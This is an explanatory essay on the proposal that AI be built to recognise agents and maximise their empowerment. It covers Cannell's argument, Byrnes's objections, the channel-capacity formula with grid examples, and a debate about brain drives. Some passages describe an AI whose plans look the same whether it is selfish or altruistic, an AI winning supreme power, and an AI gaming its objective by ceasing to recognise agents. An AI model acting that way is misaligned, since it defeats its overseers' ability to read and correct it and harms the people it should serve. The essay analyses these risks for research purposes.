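# Can recognising agents and empowering them serve as simple, universal objectives for AI?

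## The claim, and what "simple" and "universal" mean in it

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in the interest of the people they affect. Telling a system what people value is hard, because human values are many, they conflict, they shift over a lifetime, and nobody has a complete list. Some alignment writers therefore propose that an AI needs only to find the agents and increase their empowerment. An agent here is a system that acts toward ends, such as a person or an animal, and empowerment is roughly the range of futures that an agent can bring about. They reason that a person who can reach more futures can pick the good ones, so the AI's makers never have to write down which those are.

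*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the boldest version of the claim, that a safe AI "simply needs to empower us". The "almost" in the title qualifies this. In the discussion under the essay, Cannell granted that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, and that an AI would need some learned model of human values for the short-term part, such as the wish to spend money on a good dinner.

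### Objectives and world models

An objective is a quantity that a system's makers design it to maximise. Many AI systems learn by trial and error from a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the learning procedure strengthens behaviour that led to high numbers. The early papers on empowerment use the term "utility function", which plays the same role here. If the rule leaves out something the makers care about, it can reward behaviour they don't want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible dirt scores as well by covering the dirt as by removing it.

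To raise a future quantity, a system also has to make predictions. It does this with a world model, which is what it has learned about how the world works. In its simplest form, a world model consists of a set of possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given each action. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses a model of this form for its own version of the proposal. Cannell expects any powerful AI's world model to contain models of the AI itself and of other agents, because the AI could not predict much without them. The proposal relies on this because an AI can aim to empower only the agents that its world model represents.

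### Where the idea comes from

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005 as a theory of what might drive animals and robots, not as a safety proposal. In *Empowerment*, they complained that designers of adaptive systems had to invent and tweak a new utility function for each case, and they suspected that nature had found something more general. A bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status and a person seeks money, and having more of any of these gives its owner more options. They found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where strategy advanced once players learned to seek positions with more "mobility", the number of moves open to a player.

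From such cases they hypothesised that a "local and universal utility function" helps individuals survive. They argued partly from evolution. Learning through deaths is harsh and populations are often small, so an animal would benefit from a quicker signal of whether its situation is improving. "Local" meant that the animal could work out the signal without endless past experience or knowledge of the whole world. "Universal" meant that one function would serve every species, while adapting to each one's body and habitat.

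*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a later survey of the field, added that the measure should be independent of any task. It gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out how their lives would go with and without it. The survey also says that none of the work up to then was a conclusive argument for the hypothesis.

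"Universal" has since gained a second meaning. In the mathematical sense, empowerment is universal because one can compute it for any agent and any world that one can describe with probabilities. In the practical sense, it is universal if having more of it helps nearly every agent, whatever the agent's goals. The practical sense depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals seek the same means, such as resources and options. Cannell needs both senses. The mathematical one is easy to grant, but it does not imply the practical one. Salge and colleagues point out that a system that maximises its empowerment will not go to a state that offers few options, even if its designer wants it to.

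### From a light switch to the formula

The mathematics comes from the theory of communication. Take a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off. An observer who has not looked at it faces one bit of uncertainty, which information theorists call entropy and write as H. Now let the observer learn the position of the switch. If the wiring is sound, no uncertainty remains, so the switch carried one bit of information about the lamp. If the switch has no connection to the lamp, all the uncertainty remains and the switch carried nothing. Mutual information, I, is the size of this reduction. For an action A and a resulting state S,

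I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where the last term is the uncertainty about S that remains once one knows A.

This number depends on how people use the switch. If somebody leaves it up all year, the lamp stays on, so there is no uncertainty to remove and the mutual information is zero, even though the switch works perfectly. The channel capacity measures what the switch could do. It is the largest mutual information that any pattern of use can produce. For a switch that always works, it is one bit, reached by using both positions equally often. For a switch that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits.

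Empowerment is this same quantity with an agent at the switch. The agent's actions are the message and the world is the wire. An agent with a hundred different actions that all end in the same result has no empowerment at all. Formally, the n-step empowerment of an agent in state s is

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁ … Aₙ ; Sₙ | s), with the maximum over all distributions p(A₁ … Aₙ).

Here A₁ … Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, where n is the planning horizon, Sₙ is the state of the world after the last action, and p is any probability distribution over the possible action sequences. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and does not adjust it along the way, which is known as open-loop.

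The 2005 papers measure the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own sensor reading, whereas the formula above uses the state of the world in place of the sensor reading. Cannell prefers the state because an agent that maximises control over its own sensor could score highly with little more than a mirror. The definition has otherwise barely changed in twenty years. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses the channel capacity between an open-loop action sequence and the resulting future state.

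### Counting cells on a grid

The formula is much simpler in a world without chance. Each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the outcome. The agent does best by making every state it can reach equally likely, and empowerment is then log₂ of the number of those states.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv worked this out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) for an agent on an endless grid of square cells. At each step the agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. In one step it can reach 5 cells, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In two steps it can reach 13, which gives 3.70 bits. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells.

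The two-step case also shows why the definition contains a maximum. There are 25 two-step sequences but only 13 end cells, because several sequences lead to the same place. Five of the 25 bring the agent back to where it began, while only one leads to the cell two steps due north. An agent that picked sequences at random would land on its starting cell a fifth of the time, and the mutual information would be about 3.54 bits. The mutual information reaches 3.70 bits only if the agent favours the sequences with rare endings. The maximum measures what the agent could do. An agent that maximises empowerment moves toward states where this maximum is high, rather than picking its actions from the distribution that achieves it.

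If the grid has walls around it and the agent stands in a corner, moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is, so three of its five actions have the same result. It can reach 3 cells in one step (1.58 bits) and 6 in two (2.58 bits). An agent whose only goal is to raise its empowerment would walk out of the corner.

| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
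|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

The same is true of mazes. In the same paper's ten-by-ten maze, one-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in cells with a single exit to 2.32 bits, the open-grid value.

With a box added to the open grid and a horizon of five steps, an agent with no box nearby can reach 61 cells, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. A box that the agent cannot move blocks some paths, and empowerment near it falls as low as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment near it to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of agent position and box position counts as a separate outcome. The same formula covers both cases, which illustrates the mathematical sense of "universal". But the gain depends on what one chooses to count. It disappears when the agent's sensor leaves out the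 box's position, even though the agent can still push the box.

An AI with this objective would apply the measure to someone else, which makes it other-empowerment. Suppose a person stands in the corner and a box they cannot move fills one of the two neighbouring cells. The person can reach 2 cells in one step and 4 in two. An AI that removes the box raises the person's two-step empowerment from 2 bits to 2.58, and it needs no information about where the person wants to go.

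### Short, learnable, cheap

Writers who call this objective simple can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

"Simple" can mean that the objective is short to write down. The formula for empowerment fits on one line and applies to both a bacterium and a bank customer. Most of the difficulty is in its terms. The probabilities have to come from a world model, and somebody has to decide what counts as an action, what counts as a state and how large n should be. There is no equally settled formula for recognising agents. Cannell suggests defining them as systems that maintain a high-capacity channel from their actions to future states of the world, which would make both halves of the objective a single idea.

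They can also mean that a learning system acquires the concept easily from ordinary experience, without special help. Small children learn "dog" quickly, though few adults could give a definition that classifies every case correctly. Cannell's claim that agency is "relatively easy to recognize" is partly of this kind. It could be true even if no short formula for agency exists.

"Simple" can also mean easy to compute, which exact empowerment is not. With five actions there are 25 sequences of two steps, nearly ten million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. On a grid without chance, one can count the reachable cells and ignore the sequences. This doesn't work when actions have uncertain results. The standard method is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly improves a guess at the best distribution over sequences and has to compare all of them. For actions and sensors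 that vary continuously, as a robot's do, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) reported no generally applicable algorithm, only approximations. Cannell concedes that the true capacity is infeasible to compute over long horizons and also relies on approximations.

The difference between an objective that is short to state and one that is easy to compute matters most in the argument about brains. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, treats the brain as a learning system with its own reward function. Byrnes calls the signals in that function, such as pain and the taste for sweetness, innate drives, and says the genome supplies them. Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, estimated that a full description of the human reward function would take "thousands of lines of pseudocode", and Cannell found that reasonable.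 Such a description is long, but a brain can compute each item in it with little effort. Empowerment can be stated in one line, but Byrnes calls it "not realistically computable" as a drive. Cannell disputes this and holds that infants do learn from some approximation to it. So a writer who calls empowerment simple and a writer who denies it may both be right, if one means the length of the formula and the other means the computation it requires.

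### Writing the formula in, or pointing at a concept

There are also two ways to give an AI the objective. Its developers can write the formula in directly and let the AI's world model supply the probabilities. Or they can rely on the AI to learn a concept of empowerment from human language and from examples of people helping each other, and then find a way to make the AI pursue it.

Byrnes argued against relying on the learned concept of empowerment in a comment under Cannell's essay. Byrnes has such a concept too, but it doesn't tell Byrnes how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. An AI that learned the concept from everyday examples would probably be just as lost in situations far from those examples. Byrnes proposed that people instead work out a robust approximation themselves, write down the formula, invent a technical word for it, and train the AI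 on many worked examples.

Cannell answered that the essay had never relied on a learned concept of empowerment, because the formula was to be the AI's core utility function from the start. But Cannell's design still needs agency detection, which means deciding from observations which things are agents. The AI predicts future states of the world, locates the other agents in them, and passes their states to a module that estimates empowerment. Although the module uses a formula, the world model that locates the agents is learned.

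The two routes also fail in different ways. A written formula stays fixed, but it may be a proxy, a measurable stand-in that differs from what its designers meant. A learned concept may be closer to what people mean by the word, but it can be vague and can change as the AI learns more.

### The main positions

Cannell holds that other-empowerment is a safe long-term objective because nearly all long-term goals depend on the same means. Byrnes replies that human brains run on many specific signals, and that empowerment is at most a loose description of their combined effect. In a later essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that the everyday concepts of agency and empowerment are simple but rest on a mistaken picture of free will, and may have no exact definition. Heitzig and Potham, in line with *Model-Based Soft Maximization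 of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), think that an AI doesn't need to know people's actual goals, provided that it measures how many possible goals they could attain instead of measuring channel capacity. Some of Cannell's commenters object that an AI which maximises a person's options will obstruct the person whenever they want to use those options up. Another objection is that if people see agency in animatronic robots, which play fixed or nearly fixed lifelike movements and pursue no goal of their own, then the ease with which people recognise agents is poor evidence that they recognise them correctly.

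## The case that both ideas are simple and universal

In his essay on empowerment, Jacob Cannell argues from the example of the brain. He starts from the claim that evolution has already turned a few simple objectives into values as complicated as ours, so the makers of an AI might manage something similar.

### One learning algorithm and a few goals

Cannell thinks the adult brain is complicated mainly because of what it has learned. He thinks the machinery that learns is fairly uniform, and that its parts can take on very different jobs. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell (2022) gives the example of people who lose their sight. The brain regions that normally handle vision can learn to handle echoes instead, so that the person can get around by a kind of sonar. He also regards the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, which would mean that our abilities come more from size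 and experience than from new specialised parts.

Cannell extends this argument to values. Natural selection favours whatever leads to offspring, but offspring arrive too late for a young animal to learn from the result. For humans, he puts the delay at 32 years, or about a hundred billion brain cycles at 100 per second. A 20-watt brain cannot plan that far ahead, and a child gets no signal of its reproductive prospects along the way. So the brain needs a nearer goal that also leads to offspring. Because of instrumental convergence, a brain that pursued empowerment early in life would mostly be doing what later reproduction requires.

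Cannell derives other motives, such as curiosity, from empowerment. A newborn can't yet predict what its own movements do, so it has to learn about its body and surroundings before it can steer toward states with many options. Cannell treats curiosity and empowerment as stages, even though formulas for curiosity often reward surprise and an agent in control of its surroundings is seldom surprised. In his account, an intelligent agent looks first for surprises, then for control, and finally uses the control it has. He explains the wish for status in a similar way, since much of what a person can bring about depends on other people. The main exception he allows is sexual attraction, along with the love and empathy that tie individuals to family and allies. An animal driven only by empowerment would accumulate food and wealth but rarely spend any of it on children.

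Salge, Glackin and Polani called the general idea the behavioural empowerment hypothesis. It holds that evolution produced organisms which, when they have no specific goal, "behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment". The hypothesis doesn't apply to a hungry animal with food in front of it, because that animal has a specific goal. "As if" means that the organism need not compute anything like a channel capacity, just as a bacterium swims toward sugar without computing one.

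This makes the hypothesis easier to believe but limits what follows from it. In the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Byrnes pointed out two ways to read the claim about status. The genome may make people want empowerment, and they learn during their lives that status helps. Or it may make people want status directly, a drive that survived because status tended to empower their ancestors. Only on the first reading would a person who wants status really be after empowerment. Cannell answered that the drives form a hierarchy, in which fitness leads to empowerment and empowerment leads to curiosity and fun, and that evolution found various approximations along the way. His answer is compatible with the behavioural hypothesis but leaves open how many separate approximations the genome contains.

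Cannell's evidence comes largely from artificial agents. Programs that maximise some approximation of their own empowerment learn to use keys and escape predators in grid worlds, and to walk, hop and open doors in richer simulations. He also cites Matusch, Ba and Hafner's *Evaluating Agents Without Rewards* (2020), which found that empowerment and related measures explain how people play video games better than the game's own score does. But he has noted that two of the related measures, how much the player learns and how varied the player's input is, fitted the human players better than empowerment did, which weakens the support for his case. He suspects that the approximation of empowerment may be the cause.

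The difference matters little to Cannell, because he uses "empowerment" broadly, for any general drive that improves an agent's ability to control the long-term future, including curiosity. This broad use affects his claim that the principle is simple, because the one-line formula describes only one of the drives that his account of human values relies on.

### A selfish AI and an altruistic one

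The AI that Cannell describes would develop similarly. At first its world model is poor, and it acts more or less at random or copies human behaviour. Once the model predicts well, the AI can pass the predicted state of any agent, including itself, to its empowerment estimator and follow the plan that scores best.

Cannell describes the selfish AI and the altruistic AI in the same words, except that the selfish one passes its own state to the estimator and the altruistic one passes the states of others. This swap is possible because the measure is general. Klyubin and colleagues meant it to apply to any apparatus with sensors and actuators.

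For example, suppose a robot and a person share an electric cart with one seat. By evening, either could be at any of eight places with the cart, but at only two on foot. If the robot keeps the cart, its empowerment is 3 bits and the person's is 1 bit. If it hands the cart over, the figures are reversed. A selfish robot and an altruistic robot would make the same predictions and compute the same four numbers, but only the altruistic one would hand over the cart.

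Cannell compares the altruistic version to the golden rule. The AI does for a person what they would want it to do if they were selfish or planned far enough ahead. Whether the person also wants this today depends on the claim that long-run goals converge on empowerment.

The swap is harder to make in a system that learns, because a newly started AI has no adequate model of other people and so has no states to pass to the estimator. In *LOVE in a simbox*, Cannell therefore has the AI begin with a drive for its own empowerment and shift to the empowerment of others as its models of them improve. He warns that an AI that shifts too early may learn badly or have a poor idea of whom it is helping, while one that shifts too late may already be powerful and selfish.

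Observers would also struggle to tell whether the change had happened. An altruistic AI needs resources and knowledge too, so its early plans would look like a selfish one's, and Cannell concedes that neither its words nor its actions would be conclusive. He proposes raising AIs in "simboxes", simulated worlds with primitive technology whose inhabitants don't know they are in a simulation, and inspecting their thoughts. In one scenario, an AI that has won supreme power must choose between ruling alone and giving up its life to revive and empower everyone else.

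### The four-way argument

Cannell also puts his case as an argument by elimination. He lists four statements, of which he says at least one must be true:

- Agents do not converge on empowerment in realistic environments.
- An approximate drive for empowerment is of no use to a powerful AI.
- A powerful AI will not learn models of itself and others.
- The difference between an altruistic AI and a selfish one comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

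He finds all but the last hard to believe. Convergence on empowerment seems obvious and well supported to him, and if it were false, AIs would have less reason to seek power, which would itself be good news. He also thinks that if convergence is real, some approximation of the shared path should be useful, and that an AI that could not model itself or anyone else would be poor at predicting a world full of people.

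One commenter asked why all four statements could not be false, and found no argument in the essay that ruled this out. The commenter is right about the logic. An AI could seek power as most agents do, learn faster because of a built-in drive for empowerment, and predict people well. Its estimator might work from a log of what happened each time the AI moved its own motors. Its developers could not then make it altruistic by passing the estimator a different state, because the AI has no such log for a person. They would need to build another estimator, and all four statements would be false.

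The argument becomes valid if one adds the premise that an estimator good enough for the AI's own empowerment will also work on its models of others. Cannell expects this because most of what a mind knows about minds comes from observing itself, so he thinks it will use its self-model as the template for everyone else until it has evidence about a particular individual. Chess and Go programs predict an opponent's moves with the same algorithm that picks their own. Poker players also have to allow for the opponent's style, and skill in rock-paper-scissors consists entirely of modelling the opponent. People rely on the template too, sometimes too much, as when they overestimate how many others share their opinions. These examples make the premise plausible for agents that resemble the AI, but give less reason to expect it to hold for agents that don't.

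There is a smaller gap between the claim about convergence and the claim about usefulness. An AI can collect money because its plans require it, without having any drive that measures its options. So even if convergence is real, a separate empowerment drive might add little, especially if it takes a lot of computation. Cannell replies that a learner needs guidance long before it can make such plans, but this is a claim about how learning works that doesn't follow from convergence.

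Even if the last statement is true, it is about how similar the two AIs are, not whether the altruistic one is safe. Cannell says the similarity suggests that alignment may be easier than many people expect, though not automatic, because research on one kind of AI would carry over to the other. But a team that built a reliable estimator to help people would also have built most of what a selfish AI needs.

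### Who counts as an agent

The altruistic AI has to identify other agents before it can empower them. Cannell expects this to be easy because he thinks agency is a very general concept. He cites formal work that defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. He thinks this is closely related to his own definition, under which a single measure, power over the future, could be used both to identify agents and to score them.

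He wants the notion of an agent to be broad. Asked whether such an AI would serve humanity, animals, aliens, the dead or fictional beings, he answers "maybe yes", depending on how generally it recognises agents, and adds that broader notions are probably more robust in the long term. He points out that some people already care about animals, plants and the Earth, and that some have acted on behalf of the dead or of imaginary beings. He also counts organisations and corporations as agents. He treats agency as fluid and as having levels. His smallest example is the human brain, whose two hemispheres normally work together so closely that they form one agent, but in patients whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, two agents can appear.

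Some of these cases don't fit Cannell's own definition. A dead person can no longer act, and Cannell says that empowerment falls to zero at death. A fictional character could never act on the world. A system that included them would be using a looser test than power over the future, perhaps resemblance to things that have such power. People's concern for such a wide range of things could show that agency is a general concept, but it could equally show that people apply the concept to things that aren't agents.

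The levels also cause a practical difficulty, because if a company and its employees are all agents, an AI could empower the company by taking options away from the employees. The formula doesn't determine which of them should come first. Cannell suggests that the AI could empower humanity as a whole, either through some method of weighing people's interests or by treating everyone as one coordinated agent, but he isn't sure which would work.

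A remark he made in the discussion raises a further problem for the single-measure idea. He explained that empowerment doesn't need a goal or a utility function, and that one could compute it even for an output that no agent controls. The result would be what an agent could achieve if it did control that output. For example, a random number generator wired to a city's traffic lights has a high-capacity channel into the future, because its outputs have large effects on where thousands of cars will be in an hour, but it has no goal. High empowerment is therefore not enough to identify an agent.

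More recent work suggests that a second property might be needed. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) describes a talk in which David Abel proposed empowerment and plasticity as two elemental properties of agents, much as mass and energy are basic to physics. Plasticity is roughly how much an agent's observations shape its actions. Abel defined both properties with the same mathematical tool and proved that no agent can maximise the two at once. The random number generator would have no plasticity, because nothing it could observe changes its output. This supports Cannell's hope for a short and general vocabulary of agency, though with two terms instead of his one.

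### How a crude detector can find a learned concept

Even if an AI has learned a good concept of other agents and of what empowers them, its makers still have to connect that concept to its objective, and they don't know where in the system it is. Byrnes describes this difficulty for the brain in *I don't think that theory explains quite as much as those people think it does*. A brain learns its concepts from scratch, so it stores them as a vast number of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The genome cannot refer to pattern 387294, because in another person that pattern will mean something else or nothing.

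*The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2024) points out that artificial networks also develop different internal representations each time they learn from scratch, because they start from random values. Engineers therefore cannot simply build in a module that detects a given thing. The paper's example is a robot that should have an innate drive to pick up rubbish, whatever sensors it has. The paper found very little in the literature about how to do this.

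Cannell thinks evolution solved the problem through what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. The genome fully specifies a crude detector in an older part of the brain, and the newer part learns a much better concept of the same thing. Because both respond to the same events, they tend to be active together. The brain can use this correlation to find the learned concept and connect it to the crude detector's inborn reactions.

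His example is faces. Babies are born with a face detector that he says is hardly more than a detector of smiley faces. Suppose a baby sees 100 faces, 100 lamps, 100 wall sockets and 100 cushions. The detector fires at 80 of the faces, but also at 20 of the lamps, 20 of the sockets and 20 of the cushions, so more than four in ten of its signals are mistakes. The baby's cortex has formed a separate concept for each kind of object. The detector is active 80% of the time when the face concept is active, compared with 20% for each of the other concepts, so the face concept stands out even though the detector is often wrong. Once the detector is linked to the face concept, the baby's inborn reactions to faces can depend on that learned concept, which goes on improving.

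The method depends on upbringing, because the thing that most reliably triggers the detector during the matching period must be the thing the genome "expects". Cannell cites imprinting, in which a young bird may attach itself to a person if its mother is absent. He also interprets people's sexual responses to pictures and anger at inanimate objects as traces of the same mechanism, since they are roughly what one would expect from a good but imperfect match. The anger is especially relevant here because the person is treating an object as an agent. These observations fit his theory but don't test it, and he has called proxy matching his "current best vague guess" about how the brain does this.

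Building other-empowerment into an AI this way would require a crude detector for it. Cannell considers copying the cues people use to read each other's emotions, such as facial expression, tone of voice and blink rate, but finds this rather complex. He prefers a shortcut that was unavailable to evolution. Engineers would train some early AIs in a simulated world, search them for the circuits that represent the welfare of others, and use those circuits as the detector in the next AI. This assumes that the engineers can recognise the right circuits.

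Byrnes said he would remain "very concerned" about this step until somebody showed him the exact proxy. He illustrated the danger with a person who is upset to learn that somebody else is helpless. That person can relieve the bad feeling by helping, by not thinking about the other person, or by no longer regarding them as someone who matters. Only helping serves the purpose of evolution's supposed alignment mechanism. An AI that learned to avoid a low score for other-empowerment might likewise find it easier to stop recognising the agent than to help, in which case the objective itself would have encouraged a failure of agency detection.

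The need for a match also limits how much empowerment simplifies the problem. Cannell believes that any AI raised among people will learn models of their values without special effort, and that the hard part is connecting those models to the AI's objective. An objective based on empowerment doesn't need a detailed model of each person's values, which Cannell fears would drift over time anyway, but it still requires finding a learned concept inside the AI and connecting it to the objective.

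### The reply that selfish AI has the same problems

Cannell's general answer to technical objections is that nearly all of them apply equally to an AI that seeks its own empowerment. Anyone who has shown that an AI could not empower people has "probably also found a way" to show that it could not empower itself. People who worry about AI usually expect a selfish AI to be capable of gaining power, so they should also expect an altruistic AI to be capable of empowering others.

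This works well for some objections. Calculating exact empowerment over long horizons takes too much computation, whoever it belongs to. The formula also overstates what real agents can do. Cannell notes that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the formula counts that money as within our power, although nobody could work out which keys to press. An AI that believed this about itself would plan as badly as one that believed it about its owner. An AI seeking its own empowerment would also have to keep track of itself as it changed, just as an altruistic AI has to keep track of a person.

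The symmetry breaks down because an AI knows its own action channel, or can learn it by trying things and watching what happens, but must infer another agent's. This is harder than predicting what the other agent will do, because empowerment depends on what an agent could do, including things it never does. Suppose a man never leaves his house after dark. He may be unable to see well enough, or he may like his evenings at home. The AI could predict his evenings perfectly without knowing whether he has one option or fifty. To find out, it has to ask him, guess from its knowledge of other people, or experiment on him.

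The self-model is of limited help. Correcting the formula's mistake about cryptocurrency requires an estimate of how well an agent can plan, and the AI has far better information about its own planning than about a person's. If it assumes that people plan as it does, it may credit them with options that only a much faster mind could find, and leave them with many choices they cannot use.

A selfish AI that misjudges its own power will see its plans fail, which gives it a reason to correct the estimate and the data to do so. But an AI that misjudges a person's power may lose nothing, so the error can persist unless the person can complain and the AI treats the complaint as evidence. Cannell's argument that bad approximations would hamper selfish and altruistic AIs alike therefore holds only for errors that show up in the AI's own performance.

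The reply also doesn't answer objections to the goal itself. An AI that hoards resources and never spends them may be succeeding at empowering itself. By the same formula, an AI that keeps a person from spending their own resources succeeds at empowering that person, even though it fails them. And a dangerous AI need not be built around empowerment, since it could seek power to serve some other goal. A proof that empowerment is unworkable as an objective would therefore rule out Cannell's altruistic AI but leave many selfish AIs possible.

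When commenters pressed him, Cannell made his proposal depend more on recognising agents. One commenter feared that an AI maximising empowerment might preserve people only in some mutilated form. Cannell replied that this would be a failure to recognise the person's future self, not a failure of empowerment as a goal. Later in the same discussion, he wrote that making sure the formula tracks the agents one actually cares about "seems like much of the challenge". His proposal needs the AI to recognise that a stranger in the street is an agent, which may well be easy, but also to tell which of several possible beings a thousand years from now is still that stranger, which is harder.

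## The case that brains rely on many specific signals instead

Cannell treats the human brain as proof that a learner can get complicated values from a simple goal. Steven Byrnes accepts much of Cannell's account of learning but doesn't think the goal is simple. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he divides the brain into two parts. He thinks the cortex and several regions that work with it, such as the striatum and cerebellum, run powerful general learning algorithms. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem are collections of small components that the genome specifies in detail. For example, one cluster of cells in the hypothalamus organises behaviour related to hunger.

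A general learning algorithm can learn almost anything, but something has to determine what it learns to pursue. Byrnes thinks that one brain-like algorithm with a thousand different reward functions could produce a thousand minds with very different desires. They might act alike for a while, because the same resources help with most goals. Even if we fully understood how people learn, we would still need to know their reward function to explain what they want. Byrnes places this function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

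### What the two still dispute

Cannell agreed that a full description of the human reward function might take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Both men consider sexual attraction an innate drive, and both think people learn from experience that money is useful.

Cannell and Byrnes disagree about what the thousands of lines contain. Cannell thinks most of the complexity is split roughly equally between sexual attraction and the social instincts that support altruism. He relies on a few general signals for nearly everything else. Byrnes would add separate entries for status, play, pleasant surroundings and basic movements such as standing and grasping. He expects about 30 distinct innate reactions among the social instincts alone, and guesses that Cannell expects about five.

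They also disagree about where the brain holds inborn knowledge. In Cannell's model, a brain has a reward function and a value function, which estimates how much reward a situation will eventually lead to. The genome can set some of these estimates before birth, so a newborn mouse could avoid a shadow without having a drive to avoid shadows. Byrnes thinks that the learned estimates start out random and that the brainstem produces most newborn behaviour without them. He compares the brainstem to firmware that is separate from a robot's learning algorithm and drives the robot to its charger when the battery runs low. Because of this disagreement, an inborn behaviour isn't automatically evidence of an inborn drive.

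### What an infant could know

Byrnes objects to the idea that people have a drive for empowerment, because an infant has no way to calculate which actions will empower it. The apparent evidence for such a drive is that people stay healthy, make friends, gain status, learn skills, save money and keep up with gossip, which are all things a clear-thinking adult would do to empower herself.

How much a choice empowers someone depends on what happens later. Byrnes gives the example of a man deciding in the morning whether to pocket a set of lock picks. In a city they may get him out of trouble, on a remote mountain they are useless weight, and if the police search him they look suspicious. An adult can guess where he will be in the afternoon, but a newborn can't. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. The bat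 has had no chance to learn that it will one day fly, so Byrnes thinks that each species has innate drives toward its own important movements.

He also warns against explaining a bat's flapping by an empowerment drive just because the observer knows that flapping will be useful. Such a drive could work only through what the bat has already learned, so the explanation is incomplete until it includes some way for the bat to have learned that flapping is useful.

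Cannell replies that the infant's brain learns to predict what it will sense and picks actions for the information and control they give, so the infant doesn't need to foresee anything. The brain estimates both relative to what the infant knows so far, so at first the estimates concern things like steadying its limbs, moving its head and making sounds. The same signals would make a bat flap and a human baby flail, because their arms have different shapes. He bases this on simulated agents that learned to walk with only a general reward for keeping their options open. He also allows that the bat may start with some simple inborn flapping, which learning then improves.

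The simulations show that a general signal can be enough for learning to walk, but not that human infants learn this way. Byrnes points to the stepping reflex as a sign of something more specific, since newborns make some of the movements of walking long before their muscles and brains are ready to walk. He also imagines two learners with identical bodies, one with a general empowerment reward and the other with the same reward plus a bonus for a few movements that suit its body. He expects the second to learn faster and more reliably, especially early on. If so, evolution should have favoured it. This is a good reason to expect some specific drives, but a general one could easily exist alongside them. Byrnes's bat example is also uncertain, because he hadn't checked whether bats still practise flapping when they grow up away from other bats.

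### Fear of heights

Byrnes thinks that people have no drive for empowerment itself, but that evolution gave us a set of drives which together approximate one. Fear of heights is an example. A person who falls off a cliff loses nearly all future options, so the fear protects empowerment. But the fear is a response to the drop and doesn't require the person to estimate those options. A quick temper may work in a similar way. If people learn not to cross someone who takes revenge, that person gains influence, even if he has never thought about how his temper helps him.

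Still, Byrnes doubts that the word "empowerment" explains anything. One could equally say that fear of heights approximates reproductive fitness, or simply that it stops people from falling. He also thinks the word leads people to confuse empowerment with its approximations, which tend to differ from it in new environments. For example, many people back away from the glass floor of a viewing tower although their options are in no danger, while someone with a drive for empowerment itself would walk across.

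Cannell had already granted that evolution could only approximate empowerment, but he expects the approximations to be few and general. A few general signals would be much easier to copy in an AI than a long list of fears and tastes.

### Three dark blobs

Byrnes argues that the genome has room for a long list of specific signals because inborn detectors are much cruder than the things they serve to detect. He agrees that humans' roughly 25,000 genes seem too few to specify a reliable detector for something like a tree.

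Byrnes's main examples come from the superior colliculus, a small, low-resolution visual area in the brainstem. He says there is some evidence that in humans it contains an inborn "face" detector, which responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern that faces contain. The "bird" detector in mice responds to a dark blob that expands in the upper part of the visual field. Byrnes adds that baby mice with no experience of birds run from the first one that approaches. Detectors this simple take little genetic information, so a brain could have many of them. They will also make mistakes, including some that matter for recognising agents, because a lifelike robot can have the same three blobs as a face.

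Cannell accepts much of this. He agrees that the mouse's reaction is mostly innate, though he would place it in the value estimates the mouse starts with. He proposes crude detectors for sexual attraction that would respond to things like symmetry and a humanlike shape. He was also willing to consider that a small camouflaged animal might have an innate preference for standing on a matching background. The blob detectors therefore show that specific signals are possible and need few resources, which both men believe, but they don't show how many such signals humans have.

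Byrnes and Cannell tried to settle their disagreement by arguing about landscapes. When researchers showed photographs to young children from several countries, the children strongly preferred savannas with trees, and some evolutionary psychologists take this as an inherited taste for good habitats. Byrnes finds the idea plausible because an animal in the wrong place may die before it can learn from the mistake. He thinks some simple function of what people see gives them pleasure, not that they have inborn detectors for trees or water. Cannell thinks people like to look at whatever gives them information, and that this already explains nearly everything about their taste in pictures.

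Byrnes and Cannell disagreed about the information value of a river view that someone has had from the same window for three years. Byrnes put it at roughly zero, while Cannell thought it was well above that because the light and weather keep changing. Byrnes conceded that neither theory precisely predicts what people hang on their walls. He doesn't know what the function in his theory is, and the value of information depends on each viewer's goals and knowledge, so almost any picture would fit either theory.

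### Play-fighting

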